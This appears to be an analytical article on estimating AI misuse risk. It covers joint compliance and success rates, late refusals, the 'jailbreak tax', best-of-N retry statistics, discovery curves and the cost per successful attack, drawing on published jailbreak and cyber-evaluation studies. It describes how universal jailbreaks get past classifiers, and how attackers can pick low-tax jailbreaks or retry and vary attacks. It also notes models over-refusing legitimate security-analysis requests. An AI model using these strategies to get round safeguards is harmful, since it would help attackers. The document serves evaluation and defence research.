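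### Refusals that come too late

The product *a* × *s* leaves out the 12 CyberDualEval requests that ended in a refusal after the model had already produced working attack code. Eight of these came from Opus 4.8 and four from GPT-5.6 Terra, and all 12 requests were risky ones. A version of the formula that allows for this is

joint success rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

where *r* is the share of refused requests that still leave a working result. If the threat score treats these 12 as failures, counting them as successes would raise Opus 4.8 from 35 to 43 out of 162, or from 21.6% to 26.5%. GPT-5.6 Terra would go from 67 to 71, or from 41.4% to 43.8%. An attacker who can see the files would count them as successes.

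Late refusals seem to be becoming less of a problem. GPT-5.6 Terra used about 367,000 tokens on average before a refusal, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, used about 1,500, which leaves little time to produce anything useful.

### Why CyberDualEval's own figures do not multiply

CyberDualEval reports compliance on all 1,290 requests but success on only the 401 that the team could check. Multiplying the two rates repeats the mistake in the ten-task example, and the published figures include cases where the product is too high and others where it is too low.

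GPT-6 Astra's true threat score is 0%, because it refused every request of the kind that ExploitBench tests. It attempted 425 of the 1,290 requests, a compliance rate of 33%, but all 425 were for security analysis. Multiplying that rate by its 100% score on ExploitBench wrongly suggests that an attacker would succeed a third of the time.

For Claude Opus 5.5, multiplying the two rates gives a figure that is far too low. The model complied with 37.6% of safe requests and succeeded on 78.1% of those it attempted, so the product is 29%. Its actual success rate over all safe requests with a check, which Saebo and colleagues call safe utility, is about 61%. The product is too low because Opus 5.5 attempted nearly all of the analysis requests that the team could check, but only about half of all analysis requests. This difference may be due to the wording of the requests. Those with an automatic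 check direct the model to particular files and require a structured finding, while the others provide the code and require the model to find and explain a flaw.

Averages can also mislead within a single phase. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, although a safeguard should refuse the higher-risk ones more often. It complied with about 18% of all proofs of concept, but with 24% of the higher-risk ones. An estimate of misuse based on the overall figure would therefore be about a quarter too low.

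Figures from different organisations are even harder to combine. Z.ai's own testing gave GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Multiplying these results gives a range of 54% to 84.5%. The directly measured threat score, which is between 59.3% and 63.6%, falls in that range, but it need not have, because the three sources used different tasks.

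Fasano and colleagues had to bypass refusals that Saebo and colleagues never encountered, probably because GLM-5.3 declines some openly malicious requests but none that look like ordinary security work, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. Both results suggest that the model's refusals provide very little protection.

### Failure, missing value or rerun

Evaluators have to decide how to record refusals in a capability test. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and completes 30 of the 40 it attempts. With its safeguards off, it would also complete 15 of the 60 it refused.

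| Treatment of a refused task | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30 out of 100 | 30% |
| Missing value | 30 out of 40 | 75% |
| Rerun without safeguards | 45 out of 100 | 45% |

All three scores are correct but measure different things. Counting refusals as failures gives the joint success rate, the rate a user of the public version would get on these tasks. It is the right score for estimating misuse through ordinary requests but a poor measure of ability, as the five zeros on CyberDualEval show.

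Leaving out the refused tasks gives *s*. In this example, *s* is well above the model's true capability of 45% because the model happened to refuse the tasks it found hard. If it had refused the easy ones, *s* would have been too low. The fewer tasks a model attempts, the less one can infer from *s* about the tasks it refused, and when it refuses everything, *s* is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

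SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, came close to this limit in 2026 when it compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

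If SaferAI had counted the refusals as failures, Opus 4.7 would have scored very low, and SaferAI would have had a simple conclusion about which public model gives an attacker more help. But the benchmark could not measure what Opus 4.7 can do. The Next Web also reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 can't rest on a completed run of this benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," which fits the test better.

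An evaluator can fill the gap by rerunning the refused tasks under conditions in which the model will attempt them. For a closed model, the cleanest way is to test a version with the safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to do this. AgentHarm has a substitute that anyone can use. For every harmful task, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless one on the same topic, and the score on the harmless set serves as a baseline for capability. This works for tasks such as searching the web and sending an email, but less well for exploits, since a harmless version of "break into this server" may no longer test the same skill.

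An evaluator who keeps the results for each task from both runs can also see whether the model refused the tasks it could solve or the ones it couldn't. In the example, the model would have completed 75% of the tasks it attempted but only 25% of those it refused. Its refusals therefore prevented 15 successes, whereas the same number of refusals spread evenly over the tasks would have prevented 27.

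Evaluators can run an open-weight model both with and without its safeguards, and they don't need anyone's permission. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and a modified copy without them. They tested two older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap grows with model size.

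The gap can be larger for larger models even if their safeguards are the same. If refusals fall evenly over the tasks and the modification does no damage, the gap equals *c* × (1 − *a*). For example, if two models both comply with 20% of requests, and the smaller one can complete 10% of the tasks while the larger one can complete 60%, their gaps are 8 and 48 percentage points. The larger model's gap is wider because it could complete more of the tasks it refuses.

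## How much capability survives a jailbreak

When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that works on most requests in a field. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, an attack success rate of 100%. This rate, the usual measure of a jailbreak, is the share of harmful requests that get a compliant answer, so it counts an exploit as a success even if the exploit doesn't run.

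Jailbroken models can comply far more often than they produce working answers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes tests in which jailbreaks of coding agents had an attack success rate of about 75%, but at most a third of the outputs ran as written. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. A blind human audit for *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that 14% of the answers one automated judge had counted as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. Even a successful jailbreak may produce a poor answer. CAISI found that a public jailbreak made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

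The attack success rate can also understate the danger from a capable model. If a model can solve 80% of tasks, a jailbreak that works one time in ten yields more working exploits than a jailbreak that always works on a model that can solve only 5%.

### The jailbreak tax

Evaluators calculate the jailbreak tax by comparing a model's scores with and without the jailbreak:

*t* = (baseline score − jailbroken score) / baseline score

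The baseline is the model's capability, *c*, and the jailbroken score covers the tasks it attempts under the jailbreak. If *b* is the bypass rate, the share of requests that the jailbreak gets the model to attempt, then

joint success rate = *b* × *c* × (1 − *t*)

This is the same product of compliance and success as before, where *b* is the compliance rate and *c* × (1 − *t*) is the success rate on attempted tasks.

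Suppose a model can complete half of a set of exploit tasks, and an attacker sends 200 requests through each of two jailbreaks. The first has a bypass rate of 90% and a tax of 70%, so the model attempts 180 tasks and completes 27. The second has a bypass rate of 40% and a tax of 5%, so the model attempts 80 tasks and completes 38. The second jailbreak gives the attacker more working exploits, even though its attack success rate is less than half that of the first.

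For an agent, *b* has to describe the whole run. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that having to jailbreak each turn separately would degrade performance and sharply raise the attacker's costs. If each of 100 turns independently had a 95% chance of getting through, all 100 would get through only 0.6% of the time. An attack success rate measured on single messages can therefore be far too high for agentic work, unless one jailbreak keeps working throughout the run.

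### Measuring the loss on harmless questions

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure on harmful requests because judging whether an answer would help an attacker takes expertise, and outside researchers rarely have a version of the model that doesn't refuse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

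They did this in three ways. The first was to instruct a model not to answer questions on a topic, such as biology or mathematics, and the second was to train it to refuse them. For the third, they relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals and reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. The baseline for the first two was the original model. For the third, it was a set of problems reworded to be about equally odd but harmless subjects, such as unicorns, so that errors caused by the strange wording alone would not be counted in the jailbreak tax.

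Nikolić and colleagues tested eight types of jailbreak and found that they reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Attacks that simply reversed the refusals restored nearly all of the model's accuracy, which shows that the jailbreaks caused the loss rather than the refusal training.

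They found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced capability. An evaluator therefore can't estimate *t* from *b* alone. The tax can even be negative. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.85 on 20 harmless chemistry tasks with a jailbreak and 2.75 without it, though a gap that small could be chance.

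Like any score that leaves out refused tasks, the jailbroken score is less reliable when the model answers few questions. Some of the jailbreaks got the model to answer fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, and if the answered questions were mostly easy ones, the measured tax is too low.

### Why stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on newer models. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers measured capability with five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and general science. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, since an attacker would also look for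 the most effective prompt. They chose the baseline the same way.

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its baseline score on average, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. The table's second column shows how many percentage points models gain on each benchmark when they reason before answering.

| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5, baseline and jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 (max thinking), baseline and jailbroken | Loss |
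|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous biology knowledge) | 1 | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (faults in lab protocols) | 7 | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT (virology problems) | 7 | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 17 | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 25 | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |

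Most of the 7.7% average loss comes from CloningScenarios. Without it, Opus 4.6 would have lost only 3.5%. CloningScenarios is also the least precise of the five benchmarks because it seems to have only 33 questions, as all its baseline scores are multiples of 1/33.

Zhu and colleagues think stronger models lose less capability partly because they better understand requests that a jailbreak has altered. In transcripts from three of the models, accuracy closely tracked how often the model understood the question. Haiku 4.5 often failed at this stage, before it could begin to reason about the answer.

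Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger models when they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Both results could hold if the tax starts to fall only above the largest Llama model's baseline. That model scored 82.8% on WMDP's biology questions, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study. The studies also used different jailbreaks, and Zhu and colleagues probably measured smaller losses because they searched for the best of ten prompts.

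These figures understate the loss in one respect. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and subtracting those 25 percentage points from both of Haiku 4.5's WMDP scores raises its loss from 33% to 47%. An attacker can't guess a working exploit, so the larger figure is the better guide for hacking.

The average over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor estimate of how much capability a skilled attacker would lose, because most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers and an attacker would choose one that does. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three models with 25 harmful biology requests. The best jailbreak got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced capability by less than 5%. The next best got past it 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced capability by 10% to 14%. If the models answered everything the classifier let through,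 the attacker would keep at least 87% of the capability with the first jailbreak and 72% to 76% with the second. The real figures could be lower, because the model's own refusals also count as getting past the classifier.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable when they argue that it is safe to release (an argument called a safety case). This conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for the researchers' employer.

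Nikolić and colleagues score only the questions that the model answered, so their *t* can be multiplied by *b* in the formula for the joint success rate. Zhu and colleagues score every question, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer, so multiplying by *b* would count some refusals twice, although refusals should be rare on harmless questions.

### From exam questions to hacking

An attack on a network takes much more reasoning than a multiple-choice test, and jailbreaks may reduce performance more on tasks where reasoning helps more. Averaged over all the models, Zhu and colleagues found a loss of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it helps least. They call the pattern suggestive, because five benchmarks are too few to establish it and the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Nikolić and colleagues found no larger loss on harder mathematics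 problems than on easier ones.

One possible explanation is that a jailbreak causes small errors that build up over many steps. Suppose it reduces the chance of completing each step by 2%. Over the 32 steps of AISI's range The Last Ones, the chance of completing the whole attack would fall by 48%. A jailbreak that barely changed exam scores could then nearly halve an attacker's success rate. The loss would be smaller if the model noticed and fixed its errors, as good agents often do.

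Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals and scored 58.6% with no jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks.

That 40% is weak evidence about how much capability a capable attacker would lose. Zhu and colleagues adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could preserve more capability. Several of the jailbreaks also failed to hold for the whole run, so a real monitor would probably have caught the agent. The losses ranged from 1.7% for the mildest jailbreak to 75.6% for the most damaging. An attacker who could test all nine would use the mildest, provided it got past the safeguards.

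OpenAI made the most direct measurement on cyber tasks by running its best universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of memory errors in real software.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI improved the safeguards | 0% |

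The first two rows give a tax of 0.7%, which is small enough to be chance. The tasks involved hundreds of tool calls, so any errors the jailbreak caused at each step did not build up into a noticeable loss. With *c* at 83.6% and *t* at 0.7%, the joint success rate of 10.0% in the third row implies a bypass rate *b* of about 12%, assuming that the blocking fell evenly on easy and hard tasks. Almost all of the protection came from blocking rather than from damage to the model's work.

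OpenAI chose this jailbreak because it was the best one it had found, so the capability lost under it should be compared with the smallest losses in the other studies, not with their averages. The results are then close, at 0.7% on CyberGym, 1.7% in the agentic biology test and about 2% for Opus 4.6 with the best jailbreak on exam questions. UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 are similar. OpenAI reports that AISI's jailbreaks allowed long agentic work on finding and exploiting flaws, and "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public offensive benchmarks. AISI knew more about the safeguards than a real attacker would, which makes a jailbreak easier to find but doesn't explain why the model would work better under it.

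CyberGym tests models on individual programs, so a tax near zero there may not carry over to an intrusion into a whole network. By September 2026, OpenAI was using the loss of capability on ExploitBench to help rate the severity of cyber jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra. (Anthropic, which has proposed its own severity framework, says that developers and governments have not yet agreed on one.) But OpenAI believes that ExploitBench scores may be too high because models could have seen the flaws in training. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce capability least when a model can rely on recall, so a benchmark of familiar flaws may also make the tax look too small. A harder test would be to measure the tax on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, which uses flaws from June to August 2026 and on which Astra's success rate is 31.5%.

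In OpenAI's first results with Astra, cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench while the safeguards were on. The safeguards could have blocked every attempt, or the jailbreaks could have ruined the model's work, so the results don't show how much capability the jailbreaks removed. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the same jailbreaks with blocking switched off, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. If blocking is the whole explanation, the next jailbreak that gets past the safeguards could give an attacker nearly all of Astra's capability.

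## Attempts until a success

The joint success rate describes a single request, but an attacker can usually send more than one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. So

chance of success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Even an attack with a low success rate is likely to work if it is repeated enough times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of working within 90 attempts and 98% within 400.

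The average number of attempts until a success, *m*, follows from the same assumptions. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and they still need an average of *m* more. That gives *m* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *m*, so *m* = 1/*p*. At a joint success rate of 9%, the average is about 11 attempts, but the number varies widely. More than half of attackers would succeed within eight attempts, about 35% would still have no success after 11, and it would take 32 attempts to reach a 95% chance of success.

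Retrying also narrows the gap between models. If the true success rates of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones are 60% and 30%, their chances of at least one success would be 94% and 66% after three attempts, and more than 99.9% and 97% after ten. This assumes the attacker can tell which attempt worked. That is easy with an exploit, which either runs or doesn't, but much harder with ten plausible answers to a technical question.

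### When requests differ

Suppose an evaluator tries each request in a set once and 10% succeed. That score doesn't determine how many would succeed with more attempts. If every request has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, ten attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 65% of them. If one request in ten always works and the rest never do, ten attempts will still succeed on only 10%, and so will a thousand.

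Real sets of requests fall in between. Putting their average rate into the formula overstates the result, because extra attempts are wasted on requests that already work.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the whole set, it usually shrank far more slowly, roughly as a fixed power of the number of attempts, because the easy requests succeed early and the ones that remain have tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request eventually worked on it, so there was no group of requests with tiny success rates to slow the average down.

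*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one jailbreak method got GPT-4.1-mini to comply with 67% of 159 harmful requests within 200 attempts each, and 75% within 1,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 99.6%. Another method did worse than the first on a single attempt, but was ahead by 15 attempts and reached 93% at 1,000. Ranking jailbreaks by their success on a single attempt can therefore give the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

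Few evaluators can run 1,000 attempts per request, so they need to forecast from fewer. The obvious method, applying the formula separately to each request's success rate over 100 attempts, can underestimate success. For the first jailbreak, it predicted 63% instead of 75%. A request that never succeeds in 100 attempts gets a measured rate of zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed in any number of attempts.

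Feng and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how success rates vary across requests and allows for rates too low to show up in 100 attempts. The share of requests that have still not worked after *N* attempts is then approximately

share after *N* = share after *n* × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

where *n* is the number of attempts in the test and α comes from the fitted curve. This predicted 74% for the same jailbreak. Over 12 combinations of jailbreak, model and grader, it cut the average error from 12.0 to 1.7 percentage points. Turned around, the formula estimates how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. In three cases, estimates based on 200 attempts were off by between 4% and 19%, though the true answers, from 223 to 484, were not far beyond the tested range. Longer forecasts are less certain, because *Escaping Alignment* reports that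 the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

### Discovery curves

Many tests end before any attempt succeeds. If an evaluator stops after ten failures, they know only that a success would have taken more than ten attempts. Statisticians call this a censored result. Leaving it out of the average, or recording it as a success on the tenth attempt, makes the model look easier to break than it is.

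Medical researchers developed survival analysis to deal with the same problem, which they face when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the number of responses a model gives before the first unsafe one. The number of attempts until a success has a clear meaning even when the success rate changes from one attempt to the next.

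*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) used this approach to test agents on 176 prompts from AgentHarm, covering 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each. For each prompt, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy, and stopped at the first success. A strategy succeeded if a language model judged that the agent had completed every step of the plan.

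The discovery curve, *D*(*s*), is the share of prompts on which the attacker has succeeded by strategy *s*. Two agents can reach the same height at the tenth strategy by very different routes, so Talokar and colleagues also add up the curve:

restricted mean = *D*(1) + *D*(2) + … + *D*(10)

Two agents can have the same attack success rate even if the attacker has to try more strategies against one of them. Suppose an attacker eventually succeeds on 60% of prompts against each agent. If every success against the first agent comes on the first strategy, its restricted mean is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If every success against the second comes on the tenth, its restricted mean is 0.6. The average number of strategies tried per prompt is 10 − restricted mean + *D*(10), which is 4.6 for the first agent and 10 for the second.

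The table gives the average harm score, which is AgentHarm's measure of how much of a task the agent completed, and the share of prompts on which a strategy succeeded.

| Agent | Harm score, single message | Harm score, up to 5 strategies | Harm score, up to 10 strategies | Prompts with a success within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 57% | 62% | 68% |
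| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 48% | 51% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24% | 30% | 34% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 28% | 32% | 29% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most harmful agent after a single message but the third most harmful after ten strategies. Ranking the agents by restricted mean gives the same order as ranking them after ten strategies.

The increase from the second column to the fourth has two possible causes. The attacker could hold a conversation, and it also got up to ten tries, with the harm score taken from the best one. Separating these causes would require a test that repeats the single message ten times. The last five strategies added only three to five points for each agent, so most of the benefit came from the earlier ones.

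### Trying many variants of an attack

An attacker can also vary the attack instead of repeating it. Many jailbreaks have settings that the user must choose, and researchers often publish only the result for the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. Variant sensitivity shows how far the best variant is from the average:

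variant sensitivity = (best success rate − average success rate) / best success rate

It is 0 if all variants work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Two variants that each succeed on half the requests have a union coverage of 50% if they succeed on the same half and 100% if they succeed on opposite halves.

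Maple and colleagues tested two families of jailbreak, called PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 harmful requests.

| Family and model | Variants | Best | Average | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 0.42 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
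| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant of bijection learning worked on only 17 requests, but 43 were vulnerable to at least one variant. A developer who fixed only those 17 would leave the other 26 vulnerable.

Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which variants the researcher includes. On Mistral-7B, the six of the 36 bijection variants that share the best value of one setting average 66%. If Maple and colleagues had tested only those six, variant sensitivity would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80, though the best variant would have been just as dangerous. The average matters for an attacker who picks settings blindly, but an attacker who can test the settings first will use the best ones.

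Union coverage is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it combines the effect of varying the prompt with the effect of making more attempts. Trying 36 variants takes 36 attempts at each request, and the study doesn't test the best variant with 36 attempts. Talokar and colleagues' results in seven languages have the same limitation. The attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 53% of prompts in the most effective language and on 77% in at least one of the seven. No language was clearly easier or harder than English for that model, so much of the gain may come from having up to 70 attempts instead of ten. If all the prompts had been equally hard and the results in each language independent, the combined figure would have been about 99%. The actual figure was much lower, which is another sign that prompts differ widely in difficulty.

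Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing an attack with the original request, given the same number of attempts. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak. With one try each, none succeeded. After 100 tries each, a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while an informal manual check found one for about 42%. A jailbreak that scored 50% after 100 attempts would therefore have done no better than repeating the original requests.

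### Grading errors add up

When Nguyen and colleagues graded the same experiment by searching for refusal phrases, the success rate was 100%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

A grader's false positives distort the result more as attempts increase, because a single one makes the whole request count as a success. If the false-positive rate is *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. At the 2.3% rate of FAR.AI's grader, a test would wrongly report a success on 21% of requests after ten attempts and on 90% after 100, even if the model never complied. Missed successes matter less over many attempts, because the model may comply again and the grader may detect it then.

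One remedy is to grade each success several times. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the grader returned a harmful verdict ten times out of ten. This lowered measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader, so it came from inconsistent grading rather than the attacks. Their test used only ten requests, and repeated grading can't fix a mistake the grader makes every time. For exploits, evaluators can avoid most of this problem by running the code, as CyberDualEval does.

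### What a test with no successes shows

If *k* attempts all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. To find a reasonable upper limit, an evaluator can ask which rate would produce *k* failures in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ᵏ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *k* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*k*

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees 100 failures and no successes can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. The approximation is rougher for short tests. After ten failures, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

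The rule is common in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Evaluators can replace the 5% to get a different level of confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small trials. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*k*.

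Even a low success rate per attempt can let an attacker through, because the attacker can also make many attempts. After 100 failures in a test, the true rate could still be 3%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker has at most a 10% chance, the evaluator would need about 2,800 failures in a row, or 28 times the attacker's number of attempts.

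It also matters whether the failures came from one request or many. In CyberDualEval, five models failed on all 162 risky requests, each tried once. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.9% on their average success rate for requests of that type. An average of 1.9% could mean that every request has a small chance of working or that about one in 54 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who found the right request would not need to repeat it.

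### When one attempt affects the next

All these formulas except the discovery curve assume that attempts are independent. Davidov and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when an attacker revises the prompt after each refusal, or when the model's responses depend on earlier ones. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed sooner than the formulas predict.

Providers can make later attempts harder. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to an account ban with probability *q*. The attacker continues until one or the other happens, so

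chance of success before a ban = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

With a success rate of 9% and a 10% chance of a ban after each failure, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If half of all failures led to a ban, the chance would be 17%. Without bans, the attacker would eventually succeed. A test on an account that the provider has agreed not to ban will therefore overstate what an ordinary account can achieve over many attempts.

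A provider can also patch a weakness, as OpenAI did after testing its best jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. After a patch, the results of earlier attempts are a poor guide to later ones. Bans and patches don't affect an open-weight model that attackers run on their own hardware, so a constant success rate is a more realistic assumption for such models.

In a real intrusion, a failed attempt may alert the target. Evaluators can reset a cyber range after every run, but a company that notices an attack may change passwords or disconnect machines. Suppose the first attempt has a 30% chance of success and each failure halves the chance for the next. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 45% of the time, compared with 66% if the chance stayed at 30%. An attacker could avoid this drop by moving to a new company after each failure, but then the formula would give the chance of breaking into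 at least one company, not a particular one.

Evaluators also need to say what counts as an attempt, because getting a model to comply is different from getting it to complete the task. Suppose a jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards 1% of the time, and the model then completes the task half the time. If the attacker has to start again after every failure, the success rate is 0.5%, and a success takes 200 attempts on average. If a jailbreak keeps working once the attacker has found it, a success takes 101 attempts on average, 100 to find the jailbreak and one more to complete the task.

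The gap grows when the attacker has more than one task. Ten tasks would take 2,000 attempts on average if each attempt needed a new jailbreak, but only 119 if the same one worked throughout. Retrying may be enough when refusals are occasional, as AISI has found in its own tests. Against stronger safeguards, most of the effort goes into finding the first jailbreak that keeps working.

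## Dollars until a success

Two hundred attempts are a serious obstacle at $100 each and a trivial one at ten cents. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, published in December 2025, therefore proposes measuring an attack by its expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

The expected number of dollars spent until a success is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If a model succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, a success costs $100 on average. Many criminals could afford that, although a 1% success rate sounds harmless.

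Irregular gives two examples from its own cyber challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The network challenge has the higher success rate but costs over four times as much to solve. Nearly all of that money goes on failed runs, since the attacker pays for about 23 failures at nearly $42 each for every $7 success. A failed run costs more because it can continue until it hits the limit, while a successful run ends when the model reaches the goal.

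An attacker who noticed this would stop unpromising runs sooner. If failed runs ended at $10 and the model still succeeded as often, the expected cost would fall from $965 to about $237. The metric therefore depends on the evaluator's step limit, which was 1,000 for the network challenge and 100 for the other. Irregular recommends basing the limit on what the relevant attackers can spend.

The $965 is also very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the rate came from that, the true success rate could be from 0.1% to 21%, which puts the cost per success between about $190 and $38,000. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is manageable despite a low success rate. Showing that the cost is manageable takes several successes, although one is enough to show that the model can solve the challenge.

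Even if the average cost of a success is known precisely, an attacker who budgets that amount can still fail. On the cryptography challenge, spending the average of $224 gives about a 64% chance of success, and a 95% chance would take 175 runs, or $667.

If no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular asks evaluators to report what they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the rule of three, a success probably costs at least a third of the total spent, which is about $3,300 in the first case and 67 cents in the second.

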